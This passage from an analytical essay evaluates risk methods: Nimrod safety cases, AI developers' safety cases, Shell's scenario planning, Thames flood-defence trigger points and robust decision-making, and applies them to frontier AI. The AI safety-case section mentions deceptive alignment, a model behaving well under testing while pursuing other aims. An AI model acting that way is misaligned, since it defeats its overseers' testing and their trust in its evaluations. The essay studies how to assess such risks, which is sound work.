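Haddon-Cave traced these errors to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork. *The Nimrod Review* also describes the pressure on the people preparing it from years of reorganisation in the Ministry of Defence, whose logistics branch was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years.

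The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. At 95% confidence, thirty years without a fire of this kind rule out only annual probabilities above about 10% for the fleet. The refuelling equipment was only about 16 years old when the team finished, and 16 years without such a fire rule out only probabilities above about 17%. The record also included a fire on another Nimrod, XW666, whose crew could not put it out and had to ditch.

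Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking how it might not be. He called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies". He wanted the Ministry to rename them "risk cases" and give crews and mechanics a major part in writing them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, similarly proposed that writers should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. The Ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009), *Nimrod Review*, and set up an independent airworthiness authority. The new name did not last, and the authority's manual still uses "safety case" and defines it as an argument that a system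 is safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, largely agrees with Haddon-Cave about the problems, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), but her remedy is different. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she opposed making safety cases the basis of American regulation. She summarised her reasons in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, where she said that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She blamed confirmation bias, which affects reviewers as well as authors, and argued that unless someone finds a way to counter it, regulators will do better with fixed rules drawn from past accidents. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, likewise reports research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult,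 and perhaps impossible, to produce.

A fixed rule against putting fuel couplings and hot pipes in the same compartment might well have saved XV230, if someone had applied it to an aircraft of that age. But someone has to know about a danger before writing a rule against it, so Leveson's alternative is least useful for harms that have not happened yet.

Others have tried to make challenging a safety case part of the method. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes examining a case in four ways: checking its logic, estimating the probability that its claims are true, deliberately arguing against it, and listing the risks that remain. The false statements in the Nimrod case were consistent with one another, so arguing against it would have helped only if the critics had inspected an aircraft.

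### Bad method or bad execution

Wilkinson replied that Leveson had relied heavily on the Nimrod, a "seriously flawed" example, and had said too little about regulators. In the mature offshore regimes of Britain and Australia, a well-qualified regulator challenges every safety case because its authors may be biased. Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the military keep them.

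Much of what happened supports this defence. No method can work if the adviser does not read the reports, and anyone can see without a theory of bias that a document with 40% of its hazards open is unfinished. But Lord Cullen had already heard of the same faults on the railways when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove crash, in reports published from 2001. Railway companies hired consultants to write their safety cases, the cases were written mainly to satisfy the regulations, and auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the case was adequate. If ordinary organisations keep making the same mistakes with a method, a regulator that requires the method should expect those mistakes.

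Each of the four false statements in the table also made the aircraft look safer. If the errors came from carelessness alone and were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would make the aircraft look safer only one time in 16. This pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because investigators were looking for errors that had hidden a fire risk and so were bound to find more of that kind.

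Better evidence would come from safety cases that did not precede an accident. An inspector could pick statements at random from many accepted cases and check each one against the equipment. If the problem is poor execution, cases that operators helped to write and a strong regulator challenged should contain few errors. If the method itself creates bias, even these cases should contain more errors that make the system look safer than it is than errors that make it look more dangerous. Researchers could go further with an experiment in which they plant a known flaw in a design, ask some teams to argue that the design is safe and others to list the ways it could fail, and see which teams find the flaw.

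### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has run such a programme on any scale. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, where much of the method was developed, call the evidence for its value "poor". The main study they found on effectiveness rests on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, and accounts of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. They do not conclude that safety cases fail. Most other safety activities also lack good evidence, and companies rarely share their cases or pay for the same work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. Safety cases take money from other precautions, so Habli and colleagues want studies to compare them with those alternatives and to test rival explanations of how they help or harm.

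The longest argument about whether safety cases work concerns the offshore industry. Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and said the published North Sea data did not support it. But the series he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so it cannot be used to compare the periods before and after. He also warned that everyday injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a major disaster.

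Disasters are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them. An industry that averages one disaster per decade would average two in 20 years. Even if safety cases did nothing, it would have one or none in about 41% of 20-year periods by chance. A regulator who saw disasters fall by half over two decades would therefore have very little reason to credit the safety cases.

The most favourable evidence concerns an earlier step, writing the safety case. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed how people in the industry saw the benefits and drawbacks of the offshore regime. As Wilkinson quotes it, the review found "good support" for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.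 The review is evidence that writing a safety case can make engineers think about hazards, but that evidence comes mostly from the people who wrote the safety cases.

### What AI developers borrowed and left out

The researchers who brought safety cases to AI knew of this weakness. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that they work, but notes that most practitioners consider them effective. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what a safety case might contain.

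In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety engineering and law, found that AI researchers had borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases, and cited their use in other dangerous industries as justification, but had left out much of the practice. In those industries, a safety case begins during design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers identify hazards, record them in a log, try to remove or reduce each one, and name a person who decides whether to accept what remains. Most AI safety cases concentrate on release and argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and that testing is only one step.

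For an AI model, the equivalent would be a record of decisions such as whether to remove weapons-related material from the training data or adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case with two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims. For each hazard, they make separate arguments about development, release and the period after release.

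They also found gaps in the reasoning. One published sketch places test evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. An argument is needed because a model may fail a task in a test and still succeed for an attacker who has more time or better tools. Feakins and colleagues warn that without these foundations, developers may end up with "paper safety", the kind of confirmatory exercise that Haddon-Cave condemned.

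An influential AI proposal recommends that reviewers read a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases and that defence authorities rejected them. Their historical point is fair, but this criticism is less convincing than their others because a separate team paid to argue that a model is dangerous would address confirmation bias more directly than a longer safety case by the developer.

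A fuller record of hazards would help AI developers, who have few agreed standards for what a safety case must cover. But the Nimrod team had such a record, with H73 in it, so a record is not enough. Someone also has to check the entries against the system, which is harder for an AI model than for an aircraft. An engineer could look inside the dry bay to see whether it had an extinguisher, but a tester has to infer whether a model is deceptive from behaviour that the model may be able to control.

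## Shell's oil scenarios and later tests of scenario planning

Risk matrices and safety cases both start from a list of hazards, and neither does much to identify hazards missing from that list. The UK's pandemic planners, for example, lacked a scenario they needed. Scenario planning is the best-known way of looking for such omissions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, began using scenarios in the late 1950s to describe the conditions in which weapons and military strategies might have to work. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted the idea in the late 1960s, and its experience in the 1973 oil crisis is still the standard argument for the method.

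### How planners build scenarios

Shell's version of scenario planning has no agreed set of steps. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) count published variants with five to fifteen or more. The essential steps are easy to see in the work that Shell planner Pierre Wack did with his colleagues in the early 1970s and described in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985.

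Planners start with a decision, preferably one that is costly to reverse. Shell had to decide how much to spend on refineries, tankers and oil fields that would operate for decades.

They then list the political, economic, technological and other forces that could affect the result, and separate what is more or less fixed from what is uncertain. Wack looked for things that had already happened but whose consequences had not yet appeared. Demand for oil was rising fast, and the United States no longer had spare production for an emergency. The exporting countries' price agreement with the oil companies would expire in 1975. Some of the countries with the most oil, such as Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more than they could easily spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production. Nobody knew when their governments would act on this, or how the importing countries would respond.

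The next step is to build a few contrasting futures. Planners often take the two forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, and use them as the axes of a two-by-two grid. Each corner becomes a future, and the planners write a story explaining how it comes about. The stories describe only the conditions the company would face, not its own actions. Wack's team described a future in which exporters restricted supply and the price jumped. They also worked out what would have to happen for oil to stay cheap and plentiful, as many Shell managers assumed it would. That future required several unlikely things at once, including very large discoveries and exporters willing to use up their reserves as fast as their customers wanted.

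The planners then test the plan in every future. A refinery designed for growing sales of cheap oil would make money if oil stayed cheap and lose money if the price jumped. A more adaptable plant might earn a little less in good times but survive the bad ones. Planners prefer options that hold up in all the futures. Testing a plan against a single reasonable worst case would show them only how it performs in that case. The planners of London's flood defences later compared options numerically across many futures.

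Finally, planners name early signs of which future is arriving. For Shell, one such sign would have been a large exporter limiting its production. A company cannot afford to prepare fully for every future, so it needs these signs to know when to stop hedging.

Shell's planners did not have to give any of these futures a probability. Wright and colleagues explain that the method is for exploring the limits of what is possible, and that a group decides by discussion whether a story is plausible. But Montgomery and Nelson (2020) point out in *Rise of the futurists* that thinking about possibilities instead of probabilities avoids only some of the usual errors of judgement.

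### How much credit the scenarios deserve

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab exporters cut oil production. Within months the price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) repeats the usual account that scenario planning enabled Shell to react quickly and successfully.

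Shell's planners deserve credit for describing a supply crisis before it happened. Wack had not predicted the war, but he did not need to, because he reasoned about the exporters' interests rather than the event that would prompt them to act. Shell's team succeeded at the task the UK's pandemic planners failed, but Shell's case was easier than many because the causes were already visible in trade figures and contracts.

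Shell's later prosperity is much weaker evidence of what the scenarios contributed, because nobody can observe the decisions Shell would have made without them. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) say of scenario planning in general that too many other things affect a company's results. The best-known account of Shell's success also comes from Wack, who ran the exercise.

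Selection also makes success stories weak evidence that scenarios work. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, or about 380 large American companies, reported using scenarios. If one in 20 of them would have done unusually well anyway, there would be 19 success stories even if scenarios had no effect.

It is more informative to ask whether the scenarios changed a decision. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, retell the story of a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The credit union survived. Its managers had considered futures in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, and had reduced their dependence on it. Readers can at least trace the path from scenario to decision to result, although people probably would not have retold the story if the credit union had failed.

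Good scenarios can also fail to persuade decision-makers. In 2005, planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center began developing scenarios that took account of private companies' growing ability to operate in space. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the centre's traditional assumptions. SpaceX began flying NASA's astronauts in 2020. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) summarise this case in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* and report that the rejected ideas later spread, leading to partnerships with industry and a new post of chief technologist. The evidence for that influence comes from a NASA insider's own study, so it has the same weakness as Wack's account of Shell.

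### What researchers have measured

In *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a report for the European Environment Agency, researchers at RAND and its European branch reviewed 52 publications that evaluated scenarios in some way. Although the method began at RAND, they found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made for it. They identified only one empirical study of organisations' performance, which found that companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, tended to have higher profits and returns on capital if they used scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues object that successful companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning. The reviewers also looked for retrospective studies of whether organisations that used scenarios to choose robust strategies later did better, and found none.

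Their findings on surprises are more worrying for anyone who wants to use scenarios to add to a list of harms. In 1999 an American commission on national security found that all 20 of the earlier scenario studies it examined tended to extend current concerns into the future. In a separate comparison of 22 scenario studies, only half included a sudden break with the past, and none of those that relied on formal models did. The two-by-two grid may contribute to this, because planners who use it tend to discard combinations of events that look inconsistent. Managers may also reject a scenario that describes a threat they have no answer to.

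Chermack and colleagues (2019) ran scenario projects lasting about four months at four companies and surveyed 42 participants before and after on how agile they considered their organisation. On a scale from 0 to 6, none of the four average scores moved by more than 0.11, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The sample was small, but the 95% confidence intervals rule out average changes of more than about a third of a point. This is fairly good evidence that the workshops did not greatly change participants' opinions of their companies, but it is poor evidence about agility itself, because the study had no comparison group and the second survey took place at the end of the last workshop, before anyone had had time to act differently. Managers might also rate their company more harshly after spending four months imagining trouble.

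Phadnis and colleagues studied decisions instead. They ran three workshops in which experts from transport companies, government agencies and other organisations judged possible investments in American freight infrastructure, such as ports and highways, over the next 30 years. The experts worked with up to four scenarios, each described in a 12-page brochure and a five-minute newscast dated 2 November 2037. At two of the workshops, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and again after discussing them all. The agencies intended to use the answers in their planning, which made the exercise realistic but meant that the researchers could not have a control group.

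The workshops did not support scenario planners' common claim that the method reduces overconfidence. At Washington State's transport department, the researchers compared 343 judgements from before and after the workshop. Experts gave 158 of them with the highest level of confidence before the workshop and 157 afterwards, as 51 fell from that level and 50 rose to it. At a seaport, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty. Neither result shows whether the judgements became more accurate, which nobody will know for decades.

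The content of a scenario did affect what people recommended. The researchers randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation. When experts at the seaport changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their assigned scenario, 63% of the changes favoured it. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69% of the changes went against it. This link partly reflects the study's design, since the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. But it suggests that someone who wants a project approved could help its chances by choosing the scenario in which people evaluate it. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for all judgements, perhaps because some of them had already been picturing a similar future.

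The most encouraging result was a shift toward flexible funding, which is desirable when people cannot tell which future is coming. At the third workshop, 27 experts each chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. Before seeing the scenarios, they picked the least flexible option, paying for specific projects at once, in 229 of 351 cases. Afterwards they picked it in 176. Choices of a more flexible option, which the researchers describe as allocating money to regions without fixing the projects, rose from 43 to 81. The statistical test treated the 351 choices as independent although each expert made 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it appears.

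One randomised experiment included a control group, but it tested a narrower use of scenarios. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, assigned volunteer forecasters to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, while the probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Over the first year, people with scenario training made more accurate forecasts than people with no training, but people with probability training did better still, and the researchers dropped the scenario course. The questions suited probability training because they stayed open for only about 102 days on average and covered events for which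 forecasters could find precedents, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

By 2026 the evidence was still thin. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues introduced a special issue of the *California Management Review* containing four articles: a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, a guide to using intuition, a technique for valuing investments, and the NASA case. None of these is a controlled trial. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues refer to the method's "proven advantages", but they write that researchers still need to measure the effects of scenarios and find standards for judging their quality. The Australian study shows why standards matter. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios or used them in decisions, and their methods varied so much that a company could select the futures that made it look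 good.

### How vivid stories inflate probabilities

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts' forecasts, found that scenarios can make people's probabilities worse. Econlib (2006) summarises his experiments, in which he had experts imagine various ways that Canada might break up and that Japan's economy might develop. Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Open-minded experts in the subject were affected most. Those who relied on one big theory were affected less because they were more inclined to dismiss the odd scenarios.

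Here is an invented example with four futures for a province, of which exactly one must occur:

| Future | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After, scaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 70% | 64% | 40% |
| It gains more powers | 15% | 40% | 25% |
| It leaves, and the rest of the country stays together | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| It leaves, and the rest breaks up | 5% | 24% | 15% |
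| Total | 100% | 160% | 100% |

The expert has considered each story separately and found that the detail made each one easier to believe, when it should have done the opposite. If the province has a 15% chance of leaving, and the rest of the country would then have a one-in-three chance of breaking up, the chance of both is 5%. Each added event can only lower that probability, but it also makes the story easier to picture.

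Dividing every figure by 1.6 corrects the total but does not restore the original forecast. The chance that the province leaves was 15% before the exercise and is 35% after scaling. The tournament scored forecasts by adding up the squared errors, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The expert's score worsens from 0.125 to 0.485 if nothing changes, but improves from 1.425 to 0.985 if the country breaks up. The exercise would therefore help someone who had been ignoring a real danger but mislead someone who had judged it correctly. When a harm has no record, people cannot easily tell which of these positions they are in.

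*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports an experiment in which intelligence analysts' probabilities also shifted when a possibility was split into parts. Adjusting each analyst's answers to make them consistent, and then averaging across analysts, partly remedied the problem, cutting the average error by 61%. However, that experiment had correct answers to check against, and averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

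In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners would write the scenarios, and forecasters would then answer clusters of questions about early signs of each (Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). For a scenario in which a pandemic reverses globalisation, one question might be whether trade will fall by a certain amount within a year. This division of labour is sensible because forecasters can be scored on questions that resolve soon, but it works less well for a catastrophe that gives little warning.

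### Dark speculation about frontier AI

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, which they call "dark speculation", for catastrophes that frontier AI might cause. One group writes detailed stories of disasters, including what causes each one and what might prevent or limit it. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. The writers use the estimates to refine their stories and add new ones, and the two groups repeat the process. Decision-makers receive a summary of the estimates.

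The model for this comes from American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, the US government asked insurers to estimate the cost of an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the time of day, the weight of explosive, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive caesium in the car. An insurer can make this estimate because it knows which buildings and workers it covers nearby. But the exercise assumed that the attack had happened and asked only what it would cost. The AI underwriters would also have to estimate how likely each disaster is, which is harder, and the Atlanta exercise provides no evidence that they could.

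Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model in which repeated rounds of writing and estimating produce risk estimates that are more complete and better calibrated than estimates from past events alone. The model also supports keeping the two groups independent, studying several kinds of risk in parallel, and writing detailed stories. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, and Carpenter and colleagues have not reported a trial with real writers and underwriters.

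The advice about detail is the most doubtful part. Carpenter and colleagues expect structured stories to restrain excessive pessimism, because an implausible disaster should look less likely once someone spells out every step, but detail made outcomes seem more likely to Tetlock's experts. Separating the groups may help, because the underwriters will not have spent weeks inventing the plot, but they still have to read it. Researchers could easily test this by giving some underwriters a one-line description of a disaster and others the full story. If the full story received a higher probability, detail would be inflating the estimates, because the full story describes only one of the ways the disaster could happen.

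It is also unclear how anyone would know when the writers had imagined enough. Two teams working separately could provide a rough indication. Suppose one team describes 40 distinct kinds of catastrophe, the other describes 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 are also 30% of the total, so there are about 100 kinds, of which both teams have missed about 42. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. For catastrophes, the estimate would probably be too low, because people with similar training and reading tend to think of the same disasters.

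## The Thames flood plan: acting when a warning level is reached

Shell's planners watched for early signs of which future was arriving. A plan can go further and state in advance the gauge and the reading at which someone must act. Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from the sea, works this way. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012.

London needs a long-range flood plan because a major change to its defences takes 20 to 30 years, according to *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), from the German development agency GIZ. Sea level by then depends on future emissions and the Antarctic ice sheet, and nobody can give each possible rise a defensible probability. Building for the highest rise now could waste a great deal of money, but waiting for certainty could leave the city exposed for decades.

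### What each defence can withstand

The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, opened in 1982. Upstream of it, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that would overtop these defences. Downstream, the walls are higher because they have to stop storm tides on their own.

Rising seas threaten the upstream defences by forcing the Barrier to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes it more likely to fail in a storm. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, sets the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls lets the Barrier stay open for higher tides, which keeps closures below that limit.

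The planners asked how much sea-level rise each defence could withstand before it failed. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with planning that starts from climate scenarios and needs revision whenever scientists issue new ones. A wall that fails after a rise of one metre will fail at that level whether the sea reaches it in 2070 or 2120. People who disagree about the forecast can therefore agree on how much rise the wall can withstand, and a new forecast changes only the deadline for raising the wall.

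The planners then listed what could replace or strengthen each defence. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the period from 2070, including improving the present Barrier, adding land that can store flood water, and building a new barrier further downstream. The agency expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120 whichever option it chooses, because by then the gates may have to shut on many ordinary high tides.

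Finally, the Environment Agency tracks ten indicators under the plan, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of Barrier closures. It checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives one threshold for raising the downstream walls, based on the water level at Southend that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year. The walls need raising once that level passes 5.24 metres above the zero point for heights on British maps.

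The planners could estimate that 0.1% because tide gauges have recorded the sea for more than a century. They planned without probabilities only for future changes in sea level.

### Setting the trigger early enough

A threshold tells planners when a defence fails, which is too late to start building the next one. The trigger point has to come earlier by the amount the sea will rise during construction:

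trigger level = failure level − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose a barrier stops giving enough protection once the sea has risen by 1 metre, replacing it takes 30 years, and the sea is rising by 8 mm a year. The sea will rise 30 × 8 = 240 mm (0.24 m) during the work, so planners must start when the rise reaches 0.76 m for the new barrier to be ready just in time.

If the rate doubles to 16 mm a year on the day work begins, the 0.24 m margin lasts only 15 years. London then spends another 15 years behind an inadequate barrier, and the sea is 0.24 m above the failure level when the new one opens. To be safe at the higher rate, planners would have had to start work at 0.52 m.

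*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper from the plan's development, addresses this by drawing a band of uncertainty around the predicted rise and counting the lead time back from the earliest date the band reaches the threshold. This can lead planners to build too early. If they allow for 16 mm a year and the sea rises by only 8 mm a year, they finish the new barrier 30 years before it is needed.

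The formula uses the future rate of sea level rise, which nobody can measure yet. At Southend the sea rose by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by about 3.6 mm a year from 1990 onwards. In the highest of the government's 2018 projections, it rises by 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. About 0.10 m of that rise had happened by 2018, so the sea would have to rise by an average of almost 13 mm a year after that to match the projection. A trigger based on the measured 3.6 mm a year would leave a margin of 0.11 m for a 30-year project, but at 13 mm a year the sea would rise that much in about eight years.

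The Environment Agency sets its dates by this highest projection because the defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. It also tests the plan against other rates. The plan still depends on a forecast, but the agency can correct a wrong one at the next review if it notices the error in time.

The failure level can be a matter of judgement too. The timeline in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* assumed a limit of 70 Barrier closures a year, whereas the agency now uses 50. The number of closures also varies widely from year to year. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but more than ten times in only two other years up to mid-2020. A rule based on a single year's closures would have raised a false alarm. An average is steadier but takes years to show a change, so the lead time has to include those years. At a rise of 8 mm a year,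 ten years spent confirming the trend would use up another 0.08 m.

### What the ten-year review changed

The agency published its revised plan in 2023. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* give the old and new deadlines:

| Action | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
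| Raise the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what to do about the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea had risen about as fast as the original plan expected, so the agency kept the 2070 deadline. But it decided to choose a barrier ten years earlier, to allow enough time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream work from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Underestimating planning time is an easy mistake to overlook in a method that focuses so heavily on water levels.

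According to the 2021 review, the upstream deadline was likely to move earlier because the agency had adopted a higher projection and a higher starting level for ordinary high tides, although the number of Barrier closures had not yet shown a statistically significant increase. A new estimate of storm tides was lower than the old one and on its own would have allowed more time downstream. The required wall heights did not change.

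The review also showed the value of not choosing too soon. The original plan favoured two options, improving the present Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The agency now finds that four of the seven options have similar costs and benefits, and it is keeping all seven open. But until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, and land in the estuary is in great demand.

Officials have shown that they will revise the plan's dates, but none of the large construction deadlines has arrived, so it is not yet clear whether they will take the harder step of spending money when a trigger requires it. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. Other organisations and landowners maintain the rest, and some of them will have to act on triggers they did not set.

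### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

A trigger works when one quantity, such as sea level, largely determines whether a defence fails. Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is for problems with many uncertain quantities. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for common features among the futures where the plan fails, change the plan to address that weakness, and test it again.

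*Tough enough?*, a critique of the method by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), describes an early example. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and the two together. They simulated how energy users would respond, used data and theory to limit each uncertain quantity to a plausible range, and used a search program to pick 1,611 futures representing the possible combinations. The tax and subsidy together could do better than the tax alone if users differed in what they wanted and either learned from trying new technologies or made them cheaper by adopting them. The last step in such a study is to search the remaining combinations for a future that would overturn the advice.

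Analysts who won't assign probabilities still need a way to compare plans. Many use regret, which is the difference between a plan's result in some future and the best result any available plan could have achieved there. The minimax regret rule chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, the figures are total costs in billions of pounds, including flood damage, with regrets in brackets:

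| Plan | Slow rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a barrier now | 10 (6) | 10 (3) | 12 (0) | 6 |
| Raise the walls and wait | 4 (0) | 7 (0) | 20 (8) | 8 |

Under the rule, building now is the better choice. If the analysts leave out the fast rise as too far-fetched, the largest regret becomes 6 for building now and 0 for waiting, so waiting is better. Waiting is also better if they keep the fast rise but estimate that waiting would then cost 17 instead of 20. Whoever decides which futures are plausible can therefore determine the choice, much as officials could by choosing a "reasonable" worst case for the National Risk Register.

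The rule's choice also depends on which plans are listed. Suppose someone adds the option of doing nothing, at a cost of 1, 15 or 30 in the three futures. If the sea rises slowly, building now would then cost 9 more than the best plan. The largest regret from waiting is still 8, so the rule switches to waiting, even though nobody would choose to do nothing and the costs of the other two plans haven't changed.

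Another approach is to prefer the plan that performs acceptably in the largest share of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this may bring probabilities in "via the backdoor", because counting futures gives each one equal weight. If a plan fails only when the sea rises quickly, its score depends on how many fast-rise futures the analyst generated. Supporters can reply that the method is meant to reveal a plan's weaknesses so that people can weigh them. This is a good defence of searching for failures, but it does not justify treating the share of futures in which a plan succeeds as a measure of safety.

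### Whether these plans lead to better decisions

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct experimental comparison of scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. The tool presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

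This is evidence that the presentation changes what people choose. Whether they chose better depends on how likely the worst futures were, since a strategy that guards against them usually performs worse in the others. The experiment measured success by robustness, which Lempert's method is designed to produce, so it cannot show whether robustness is the right goal.

Evidence from real plans is weaker. Haasnoot and colleagues examined 238 papers on plans that, like London's, map out sequences of actions and the conditions for switching between them. Only 18 of the papers identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set values that would trigger action. They found that few such plans had been fully implemented. Planning law calls for fixed plans, officials are reluctant to leave developers uncertain about the rules, developers press for early profits, and politicians serve short terms. American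 courts have rejected some adaptive water plans for not specifying how they would meet legal requirements.

The main benefits that Haasnoot and colleagues report are that decision-makers feel more confident and better understand risks and options. Haasnoot helped devise the approach, and the review draws partly on its authors' own experience. Another review, *Adaptation pathways*, found little evidence on how useful different versions of the approach are in different settings. Mogensen and Thorstad consider robust decision-making too new to have a suitable track record, since many of the policies it informs will take decades to show results. A quicker test would apply trigger rules and fixed forecasts to old tide records from many ports, using only what planners knew at the time, and compare how often each would have led to building too late or too early.

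### Applying the rule to AI models

*Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using methods for deep uncertainty to govern AI. Robust decision-making would need a model of how AI causes harm, and there is little data to constrain the model's assumptions about the most serious harms. If the model left out the way a catastrophe happens, running it through thousands of futures would not reveal the gap. Trigger points need less theory, and the capability thresholds in developers' scaling policies already resemble them. But the Thames method depends on a measurable indicator, gradual change and a known lead time.

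AI developers have plenty of measurements but are less certain what they mean. A tide gauge measures the water that would flood the city, whereas a test of an AI model measures its answers, from which someone has to infer what an attacker could do with its help. Engineers know the height of a flood wall, but nobody knows the test score at which serious harm becomes possible. A test also stops being useful once models answer almost every question correctly, like a gauge whose markings end below the top of the wall.

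AI abilities change less gradually than sea level. One version of a model can be well below the trigger and the next past the danger level. Developers can make the steps smaller by testing during training, but an ability may also grow by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, which makes a fixed margin unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of the longest cyberattack a model can carry out doubles every six months, that 40 hours is dangerous, and that safeguards take a year to build. The length doubles twice in that year, so the trigger must be 10 hours. If the doubling time then falls to three months, the model reaches 40 hours after six months and 160 hours by the time the safeguards are ready. Doubling the rate left the sea 24 cm too high in the Thames example, but here it leaves the model at four times the danger level. Safety buffers in AI developers' tests have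 to allow for this kind of error.

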